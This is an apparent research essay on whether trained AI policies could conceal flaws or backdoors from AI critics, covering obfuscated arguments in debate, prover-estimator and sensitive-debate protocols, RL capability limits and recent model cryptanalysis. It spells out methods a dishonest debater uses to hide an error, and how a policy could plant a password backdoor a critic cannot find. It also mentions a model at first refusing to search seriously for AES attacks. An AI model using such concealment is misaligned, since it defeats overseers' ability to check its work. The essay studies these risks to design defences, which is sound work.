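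Only the parallel search is meant to find flaws that nobody anticipated. Developers would still have to specify a question, such as how often a login function accepts a wrong password, but not how the function might fail. Christiano gives the example of a chess program that sometimes deliberately plays below its ability. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate the program's chance of winning, and the estimate would drop in those games even though the explanation never states that the program is underperforming. A critic would need this ability, but the parallel search is the only approach here without a theorem or a working example.

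Even if the conjecture is true, a search that runs alongside training can only copy a secret that has been computed. Suppose $f$ pairs each possible password with a different constant and leaves no constant out. Then each $c$ has exactly one password that works. If the policy picks $c$ at random, nobody has computed its password, so the training record doesn't contain it and the critic can't find it. The critic could still reject the program, because it can prove from the properties of $f$ that some password works, even without knowing which one.

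## Can a flaw be that hard to find without the policy knowing any cryptography?

A policy can write a long argument for a false conclusion without knowing which step is wrong, just as it may not know the password behind a randomly chosen $c$. A critic may then have no better way to find the error than to check steps at random. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Writing one requires no secret key and, at first sight, no knowledge of cryptography.

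The problem came up in work on AI debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two models argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides who wins. The full argument may be far too long for the judge, so the debaters repeatedly pick one disputed claim and split it into smaller ones until they reach a claim simple enough to judge. The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know which claim to pick. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported that in debates between people, the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest side couldn't locate.

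### Denying that a number has factors

Suppose the question is whether 8,633 is prime. It isn't, because $8{,}633 = 89 \times 97$. A policy defending the wrong answer can start from the fact that any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is about 93. It then claims that 8,633 has no factor from 2 to 10, none from 11 to 20, and so on, ending with none from 81 to 92. Together these nine claims imply that 8,633 is prime, and only the last one is false.

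A critic can find the false claim by trying 91 possible factors. Trying every possible factor is infeasible for a number like RSA-2048, which has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes. Its smaller prime factor lies in exactly one of the intervals, but a critic that could always tell which one could also factor the number. It could repeatedly halve the interval and keep the half containing the factor, finding the factor after about 1,000 rounds. Locating the false claim is therefore about as hard as factoring, and the security of RSA encryption depends on factoring being infeasible. The policy doesn't need to factor the number, because it can list the intervals without knowing which one contains the factor.

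Yet the critic can easily tell that the conclusion is false. The Fermat test from the previous section only requires computing the remainder when $2^{8633}$ is divided by 8,633. If 8,633 were prime, the remainder would be 2, but it is 5,407. The calculation takes 13 squarings, or about 2,000 for RSA-2048, and does not reveal the factors.

Because the critic in a debate can't reject the answer itself, it must both detect the error and convince a judge, who may know no number theory, that the test is reliable. The policy can reply that the critic's argument must contain a mistake too, though it can't say where. The judge then has two long arguments, one correct throughout and the other correct in nearly every step, and each has an opponent who objects to it without pointing to a particular step.

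Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest side could explain that checking a proof about primality tests is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in that proof is good evidence that there isn't one. They use the example as a simple illustration and think other obfuscated arguments are harder to tell from honest ones.

### A recipe that works for any false conclusion

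The same trick is possible in pure logic. To defend a false conclusion $F$, pick a statement $A$ that has a 50% chance of being true as far as either side knows. Then claim

1. $A$ is true.
2. If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

The first claim is wrong if $A$ is false, and the second is wrong if $A$ is true. So exactly one of them is wrong, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether $A$ is true.

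Each claim can be defended in the same way with a new statement. To defend $A$, for instance, one can pick a statement $B$ and claim both that $B$ implies $A$ and that if $B$ implies $A$, then $A$ is true. Each round of splitting doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one false, so ten rounds produce 1,024 claims. A critic who knew whether each chosen statement was true could find the false claim in ten steps, so the error stays hidden only because neither side knows.

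An argument built from unrelated coin flips would look absurd to a judge, so Barnes and Christiano give a version for ordinary language. The debater looks for a relevant claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that is probably true if the conclusion is true and about 50% likely if the conclusion is false. The debater argues for this claim, argues that it supports the conclusion, and repeats the process. If the conclusion is false, the debater soon collects false but plausible assumptions to build on.

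### Debates about physics problems

Barnes and Christiano developed this recipe while running debates about physics questions. They chose judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the judges could follow an argument but not work out the answer themselves. The published examples of obfuscated arguments concern icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each, the early claims gave no clue which branch contained the mistake, and finding it seemed to require reading every claim. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics question they used.

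A judge couldn't identify the dishonest arguments by their length and fragility, because honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two honest arguments drawn up for comparison each had around 30 claims when less than half of the argument had been written out. The largest disagreement between the two sides over a final claim was about 100% against 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side.

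The evidence is informal. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. A better physicist might have found them quickly. It was also less clear that obfuscation helped in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater could already be ambiguous or change the subject.

The debates show that people with no secret and no cryptography can arrive at this strategy by trying to win. They don't show whether gradient descent would too, because the debaters understood what they were doing and could discuss their tactics. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) takes the debates to suggest that obfuscation is "a likely attractor state in some settings". The debates alone seem too little evidence for this, but the way the reward changes as an argument gets longer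 is a better reason to believe it.

### The odds of finding one error

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the critic can check 20. The policy gets a reward of 1 unless the critic finds the error. If the critic picks steps at random, it has a 2% chance of finding the error. It would need to check 500 steps for a 50% chance.

| Steps in the argument | Chance that 20 checks find the error | Average reward |
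|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 40 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.98 |

Making the argument slightly longer always earns slightly more reward. This kind of gradual improvement helped CycleGAN learn to hide detail, and one-way functions seem to lack it. In the earlier worked example, sound programs earned 0.7, and a false argument with more than about 67 steps would earn more. The policy can get there by adding plausible steps, without having to discover a clever place to hide the flaw.

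But the slope depends on the critic's budget being fixed. A critic that checks half of the steps finds the error half the time, however long the argument is, and one that checks all 1,000 steps always finds it, provided it can recognize a bad step. Barnes and Christiano make the same point about debate, saying that with enough computing power to check every step, the debaters could write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to imitate a human judge go through them.

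No one can check every claim in an argument that is too long to write out. Suppose each claim splits into ten smaller ones and the debate goes 30 levels deep. The full argument has $10^{30}$ claims at the bottom, but the policy writes only ten new claims per level, or 300 in all, because the debate follows a single branch. If one claim at the bottom is false and the critic picks branches at random, the critic has a $10^{-30}$ chance of reaching that claim.

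Arguments that still hold despite some mistakes are much safer. If a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, 20 random checks have about an 88% chance of finding a wrong step in any version that fails.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate is an attempt to stop obfuscated arguments from winning, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2025. The policy is the prover and the critic is the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

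1. The policy answers the question, and the critic gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. The policy splits the claim into a few smaller claims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The policy picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the critic's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They split that claim in turn and continue until they reach a claim that a human can judge.

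The policy gains if it correctly predicts whether the critic's probability will turn out to be too high or too low, and loses if it predicts the wrong direction. The critic loses whatever the policy gains. In the middle of the debate, the critic's probability is compared with its own probabilities one level down, which should agree with the earlier one. At the end, it is compared with the human's judgment.

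In the older form of debate, the critic had to choose the false claim, and it lost if it chose a true one. Here it only has to report its uncertainty. Suppose the policy claims that a large number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor, but one of them does. The critic has run a primality test, so it gives the conclusion a probability of 0. It can't tell which interval contains the factor, so it says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true.

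To keep the example short, suppose the human can check an interval directly. If the policy doesn't know where the factor is either, it has to pick an interval blindly. Suppose it says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and it gains 0.1, but once in ten it loses 0.9. The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Saying that 90% is too high also gains the policy nothing on average. This remains true with more levels, as the critic's probabilities become 99%, then 99.9%.

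Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this with reviewing code that has all its logic in one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, though neither its author nor the reviewer can say where. The reviewer can doubt the code without finding a bug, and can ask for tests instead.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, there is a critic whose probabilities the policy can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. The critic needs only moderately more computation than the policy, as long as each claim splits into few parts. The bound on the critic's size contains the factor $q\,2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts, which is 128 for two parts and about 10 billion for ten.

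The proof constructs the critic by gradient descent. It starts with equal probabilities for every outcome and repeatedly corrects whichever errors the policy could exploit. But each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could run this procedure on a question whose answer they didn't know. The theorem proves that a good critic exists but leaves open whether ordinary training would find it.

### Arguments that can survive small errors

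Letting the critic express doubt creates a problem for honest policies. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 1,000 steps that are all correct. A dishonest critic can claim that exactly one step is wrong, which lets it call the conclusion certainly false while giving each step a 99.9% chance of being true. The policy knows that every step is correct, but it gains little by pointing to any one of them, because the critic's probability for each step is off by only 0.1 percentage points. An honest critic would give the same numbers in response to a false argument with one hidden error.

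Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by requiring stability. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being answered wrongly, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of changing. Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which makes $\rho = 4$. If every one of $n$ steps has to be right, then $\rho = n$. (The 2025 version defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error, which three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed.)

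An honest policy can win if it has a stable argument and knows the answers to all the smaller claims. Without stability, the method still keeps dishonest policies from benefiting, but it also rejects correct answers. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) accept this limitation in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* because a question without a stable argument gets no answer. Leaving such questions unanswered is safe, but it could exclude a lot of useful work, including most mathematical proofs and probably many programs.

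*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), describes a newer protocol that makes the trade-off more explicit. The policy labels which of its smaller claims are true, and the critic can either object that the argument is too sensitive or pick a claim to examine. The critic picks at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so it doesn't need to know where the error is. In the drug example, if the policy is lying, the critic has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false claim. If the policy says that only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single bad study would change the result, so the critic objects and wins.

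With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and about 190 debates have a 95% chance. If each claim rested on 99 studies, checking everything would take nearly a million judgments.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what a human would say about a claim is to ask. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and every step must hold. For any method that asks about 20 or so steps, the error can be placed so that the method's chances of accepting the sound argument and the flawed one differ by at most 2 percentage points. Random checking gives the same 2%. This limit doesn't apply to the primality test because that test uses facts about arithmetic instead of judging the intervals one by one.

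### What Barnes and Irving disagree about

In the comments on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. Her worry had always been how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones when both are long and fragile. Anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but that also rejects the honest ones.

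This objection seems right, and Irving agreed with her comment. The stability requirement excludes exactly the honest arguments she wanted to save. But the protocol still helps a developer who only wants to stop training from rewarding hidden errors, because it removes the advantage a longer argument had in the table above.

Barnes also gave reasons the problem may be rare in practice. Her recipe might not work for arbitrary conclusions, since it needs many relevant claims about which both sides are equally ignorant. People and models usually know many connected facts, and a false claim may soon contradict one of them. Most things the debaters know may also have a short, stable argument in their favor. She suspects that the honest debaters in her experiments could have done better by offering several independent lines of evidence. But she thinks there are exceptions, such as a model that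 has learned to translate from unpaired texts in two languages and can't explain why a translation is right.

A similar discussion followed *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an earlier post about the theory. One commenter pointed out that an obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over many claims, which is easy in factoring but may often be hard in other problems. The reply was that weaker versions are common. For example, a policy asked for the best design can offer its best attempt so far while suspecting that a better one exists. A critic with more time can often find the better design and settle the matter. Factoring is unusual because effort yields almost nothing until someone finds a factor.

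That post also proposes a way to catch a policy that pretends to know the answers. The critic multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the policy about the product's factors. The critic knows the factors, which serve as the secret key, so it can expose a false answer. But the policy could say that it doesn't know, and then the critic would need to show that its problem and the policy's are equally hard. For some other problems, nobody can efficiently create a suitable test case with a known answer.

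### A policy that knows where the error is

Another commenter asked Irving what happens if the policy knows where the flaw is and the critic doesn't. He replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, as they would if they were copies of one model. The critic must in some sense know what the policy knows, perhaps by reading the policy's reasoning. He said this fails if the policy is a stronger or very different model, and that we should then expect the policy to be able to steer arguments in ways the critic can't answer.

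In the example with ten intervals, a policy that knows which interval contains the factor can pick that interval and say that the critic's 90% is too high. It then gains 0.9 every time, whereas a policy without this knowledge would gain zero on average. Most of its reward now comes from knowing something the critic doesn't, and much less comes from answering the original question correctly.

Prover-estimator debate therefore works best against flaws that the policy can't locate. It gives much less protection against a backdoor like $f(\text{password}) = c$ whose secret $s$ the policy knows, unless the critic can get $s$ from the policy's reasoning. The claim that critics can learn whatever training installs would also be most useful against this kind of backdoor.

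### Locating errors in language models' reasoning

Experiments with language models confirm that locating an error is a separate skill from detecting one. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) explains that a bad step can look plausible at first and cause an obvious problem only later, so a checker that stops at the first suspicious step may identify the wrong one. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models looked for mistakes in their own reasoning, and 58.3% of the time they placed the mistake later than stronger reference models did.

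Strong models seem fairly good at finding ordinary mistakes. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra read incorrect solutions without seeing the right answers and marked where the reasoning went wrong. A second OpenAI model checked a sample of 48 of the 3,197 marked places, and its verdicts imply that about 90% of all the marks were correct. The two models may make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure could be lower.

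But these mistakes were accidental, and nobody had trained the models to make them hard to find. Prover-verifier games come closest to such training, and there a larger model could still find the sneaky provers' errors. The provers' solutions were short, though, which left little room for hiding that depends on length.

Debate experiments often have the same limitation. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested language models on code and logic. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals changed almost nothing. Obfuscation would matter most in long debates that split claims many times, so a short exchange is unlikely to reveal it. Irving said in 2025 that most experiments since the original debates had been too small or shallow to detect the problem. Buhl and colleagues list as an open question whether obfuscated arguments emerge in practice.

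In a more direct test, experimenters would reward a model for defending wrong answers to questions with known solutions. They would set no limit on the length of its arguments but give the critic a fixed number of checks. They could then see whether the errors became harder to find as training went on, and whether a critic allowed more checks still found them.

### Whether this counts as cryptographic concealment

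An error in a fully written argument doesn't count as that hard to find, even if a particular critic has only a 2% chance of finding it. The number of checks needed to find it grows in proportion to the argument's length, and the policy had to do a similar amount of work to write the argument. Training could probably produce this kind of hiding quite easily, but a critic with a budget comparable to the policy's can find the error.

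The factoring argument comes closer to such a flaw. If factoring is hard, no efficient critic can locate the false claim, and the policy doesn't need a key or need to understand why factoring is hard. But the difficulty comes from the number in the question, which somebody made by multiplying two large primes. A random large number has about an 88% chance of having a prime factor below 100, in which case the critic would find the false claim almost immediately. The critic can also reject the conclusion by running a primality test, which shows that the argument contains an error even if the critic can't locate it.

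The worrying case is a false conclusion supported by an argument too large to write out. The critic has no independent way to test the conclusion, and no shortcut reveals the bad step. If the steps were black boxes, every efficient critic would have only a negligible chance of finding the error, and proving this would require no hardness assumption. But real claims are connected by logic, arithmetic and facts about the world, and a critic can use those connections. Showing that the connections don't help would require a reduction to some hard problem, as for any other form of cryptographic concealment.

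This kind of flaw would explain how training could produce something the critic can't find, because training never has to find it either. A search run alongside training would also have no secret to copy. Such a flaw seems much easier for training to reach than a one-way function, since the difficulty comes from the question itself and the policy only has to avoid resolving it.

Such a flaw is also less useful to the policy than a backdoor. A policy may get its login function approved by falsely arguing that the function rejects every wrong password, but this doesn't give the policy a password that works. The harm comes from people relying on a program with a real bug that nobody has found. A critic can prevent this by refusing programs that lack a stable argument for their safety, but it will also refuse many sound programs.

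## Does it matter that language models already know cryptography?

The theorems about parities apply to a network that starts from random weights, with no information about ciphers. Large language models start reinforcement learning only after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, including cryptography textbooks, research papers and the source code of encryption libraries. A policy built on such a model can write a one-way function from memory or import a standard one, so reinforcement doesn't have to develop one from cruder versions. It only has to increase how often the policy writes a kind of program it can already produce.

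### The chance of sampling a known construction

If the policy writes some kind of program with probability $p$ and training samples $N$ programs, the chance that at least one is of that kind is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}.$$

The table gives this chance for a run of ten million programs.

| Probability per program | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 10 | 99.995% |
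| $10^{-7}$ | 1 | 63% |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| $2^{-128}$ | $3 \times 10^{-32}$ | $3 \times 10^{-30}$% |

The last row is flaw C in the worked example, where the policy has to guess a 128-bit value. If C had started at a probability of one in a million, it would have overtaken flaw B after about 35 units of training rather than 410.

For a real model, $p$ is roughly the chance that the model considers hiding something, multiplied by the chance that it then writes working code. The second factor should be high for any model that programs well. The first depends on the prompt and on earlier training, and small changes can shift it a lot. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives a harmless example of how much prompting can affect whether a model uses an ability it already has. Researchers asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve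 the known attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher. At first it wouldn't search seriously, saying there was nothing easy left to find. A researcher then wrote that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a good amount of prompting. After that message and a few more, the model found a better attack on a weakened version of AES.

Pretraining raises $p$ without changing the reward, so the reward still doesn't select for a backdoor that doesn't help with the task, no matter how often the policy writes one.

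### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen a model?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to write anything it couldn't already write. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Suppose a test has two problems. The starting model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the starting model averages 16%. With 128 attempts, the trained model averages 50% and the starting model averages 96%.

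Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva maths problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

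Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved in GSM8K, a grade-school maths test. The starting model had solved 25 of these, with valid reasoning in at least one attempt for 24. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. But training on a stronger model's answers can teach it new ones.

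Later results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossing for Qwen3-14B, an open model, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32, but both rose when the experimenters applied it directly to a pretraining checkpoint. Skipping fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, since Yue and colleagues also skipped it in their maths experiments and still saw the crossing. But they tested more attempts, and 32 may be too few to reach it.

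The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks in which a model acts over many turns. Yue and colleagues had suggested such tasks as a way for reinforcement learning to go further. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained models stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew, across several algorithms and model families. *KARL* (2026), which trains agents on knowledge tasks, reports that after three rounds of training, the trained model's best of two attempts beat the starting model's best of sixteen. Sixteen attempts is a weak test, though, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing all sixteen.

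*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the training objective instead. After 1,000 steps, a small model solved three problems from a 2025 mathematics competition that neither the starting model nor a conventionally trained version had solved. Both of those models assigned low probability to its solutions.

Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "new". *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the starting model can't solve however many attempts it gets. Taken literally, this definition is almost impossible to meet, because a language model gives every string of text some probability unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely words. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. A useful definition therefore has to specify the number of attempts.

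For concealment, the relevant number is how many programs the training run samples. A construction that the starting model writes once in a million programs has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a pass@k test with 1,024 attempts, but a training run that samples ten million programs would produce it about ten times. Yue and colleagues also discarded the least likely words at each step, which would hide some rare strategies that training could still reach.

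The claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities a model already has is therefore not very reassuring. If it is true, training is unlikely to invent a new kind of cipher, but it could still make the model use a published one often. Developers can also begin a new run from a model that earlier reinforcement learning has already improved, so the starting point can change from run to run.

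### What models can now do in cryptography

Writing a known construction takes much less skill than breaking one, and by 2026 models could find new attacks. HAWK is a digital signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for about $100,000, supervised by someone who was not an expert in lattice cryptography. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited, and it roughly halves the effective key length.

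The table combines Anthropic's figures with estimates that The Hacker News (2026) reported for the two larger versions of HAWK. LEA is a cipher for low-power devices.

| Target | Cost of earlier attack | Cost of new attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | $2^{64}$ | $2^{38}$ |
| HAWK-512 | $2^{150}$ | $2^{108}$ |
| HAWK-1024 | $2^{288}$ | $2^{182}$ |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | $2^{86}$ | Under an hour on a desktop computer |

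The larger versions of HAWK and the full LEA cipher remain unbroken. The attack on AES covers 7 of its 10 rounds and is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. It still needs about $2^{89}$ operations and $2^{105}$ encryptions of messages chosen by the attacker, so nobody could carry it out. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that, in the HAWK attack, the model applied known tools more thoroughly than people had and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

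Anthropic (2026) announced more serious findings on December 5 in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding the details but say that the weaknesses don't affect the new US standards for resisting quantum computers. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the US government hasn't said which algorithms are affected either. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) argues in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the affected algorithms are probably 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for public-key encryption and signatures. He presents this as an inference from the wording of a government advisory, and nobody has confirmed it.

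### What concealment still has to rest on

These results weaken particular assumptions, but concealment needs only one hard problem, and the policy can use any that works. The most important attacks are on public-key cryptography, which a login backdoor doesn't need. Green explains that only a handful of mathematical problems can support public-key systems, and that their convenient structure also helps attackers. Designers of symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one key, can deliberately make them messy. He doesn't expect extra intelligence alone to break these ciphers.

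The backdoor $f(\text{password}) = c$ and the signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues need only a one-way function. Both would still work in Minicrypt, a hypothetical world Green mentions in which one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography doesn't. The obfuscated programs that hide even a triggered flaw need much stronger assumptions, so further attacks could undermine them sooner.

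The quantum attack of November 2026 doesn't apply to the unstructured lattices that neural network backdoors rely on. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that two structured lattice problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers. For lattices of a fixed rank, the attack takes about $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. According to CIRG, using the attack against the smallest version of the current standard would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. A critic running on ordinary hardware couldn't use it, because it requires a quantum computer.

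Another result is less threatening than it sounds. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI both published refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler one that followed. The hypothesis concerned 3SAT, the problem of setting $n$ true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of three-part conditions. It stated that any method needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. One-way functions require a much weaker bound, because an attack only has to take more than any polynomial number of steps. For example, a function that takes $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps to invert would still qualify, although its secrets would need 16,384 bits instead of 128 to force an attacker to take $2^{128}$ steps. CIRG does mention slightly faster classical attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation.

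Shafi Goldwasser, who co-wrote the 2022 backdoor paper, argues that the foundations of cryptography are not crumbling. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) says that confidence should come from surviving scrutiny rather than from an absence of attacks. She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the published results support her on the assumptions that concealment needs. The results also suggest less confidence in problems that few people have studied, since HAWK had passed two years of expert review before a model found its weakness in 60 hours.

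### A critic that has read the same literature

A critic can learn from the same books and papers as the policy. It may recognize the kind of program that contains a backdoor even if it can't find the secret behind it. Developers can also train the critic on published backdoor constructions by planting them in otherwise sound programs. They choose the keys, so they know which of these programs are flawed, but they don't have that information about flaws the policy introduces itself.

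Skill at breaking ciphers helps the critic most when the policy departs from the literature, because an untested cipher is more likely to have weaknesses that known tools can find. Although spending $100,000 to analyse each program would be absurd, an attack on one construction can be reused on every program that contains it. Standard cryptography gives the policy stronger protection but is easy to recognize. If the critic learns to penalize familiar constructions, training pushes the policy back towards inventing its own, and the difficulty of learning cryptography from scratch matters again.

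Known constructions also look out of place in most ordinary work. A program that sorts invoices has no obvious use for a digital signature check or an unexplained 256-bit constant. Security software is harder to judge because it contains such things for good reasons. As a partial solution, cryptographers ask designers to derive their constants from a public source, such as the digits of $\pi$. If $f$ stretches its inputs, there is almost certainly no secret input that produces such a constant, as with the random constants in the earlier example. By demanding such a derivation, the critic could accept harmless constants without having to distinguish them from harmful ones by inspection.

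### Rejecting what the critic cannot follow

A more general defence is to reject any output that the critic can't understand, whether or not it finds a flaw. Training then gives no reward for a backdoor that no efficient critic can demonstrate, if the backdoor makes the program hard to follow. But the critic will also reject some sound work. Suppose one program in 10,000 contains a hidden flaw and the critic can't follow 500 of the sound ones. Rejecting everything it can't follow would discard 500 good programs to stop one bad one. That may be reasonable for software that controls a power station, but not for a spreadsheet.

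Training under this rule should reduce the drawback, since the policy gets more reward for programs the critic can follow. But some useful work may have no simple version, and training for clarity can reduce accuracy, as it did in the original prover-verifier games.

A reviewer who rejected anything hard to follow would have thrown away the AES attack, which was a real advance. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They weren't cryptographers, and the team spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the result and write it up. The HAWK attack was much easier to accept because anyone can run its code, without understanding why it works, and recover a key from a weakened version of HAWK within hours.

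This suggests a narrower rule: reject work that the critic can neither understand nor verify in some other way. For a login function, the policy could supply a machine-checked proof that the function accepts only the correct password. A function with a working backdoor can't have such a proof, because the statement is false. The critic could therefore reject the program for lacking a proof, without finding the secret. But Green warns that such proofs depend heavily on the wording of the theorem, and checking that wording often takes a human expert. Much of the work people want from AI, such as research advice, also has no precise statement to prove.

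The narrower rule also relies on the critic detecting when it has failed to understand something. Green finds that models are much better at producing misleading results that look real than real ones. A critic that wrongly classifies such a result as understood will accept it, and a rule about opaque work won't help.
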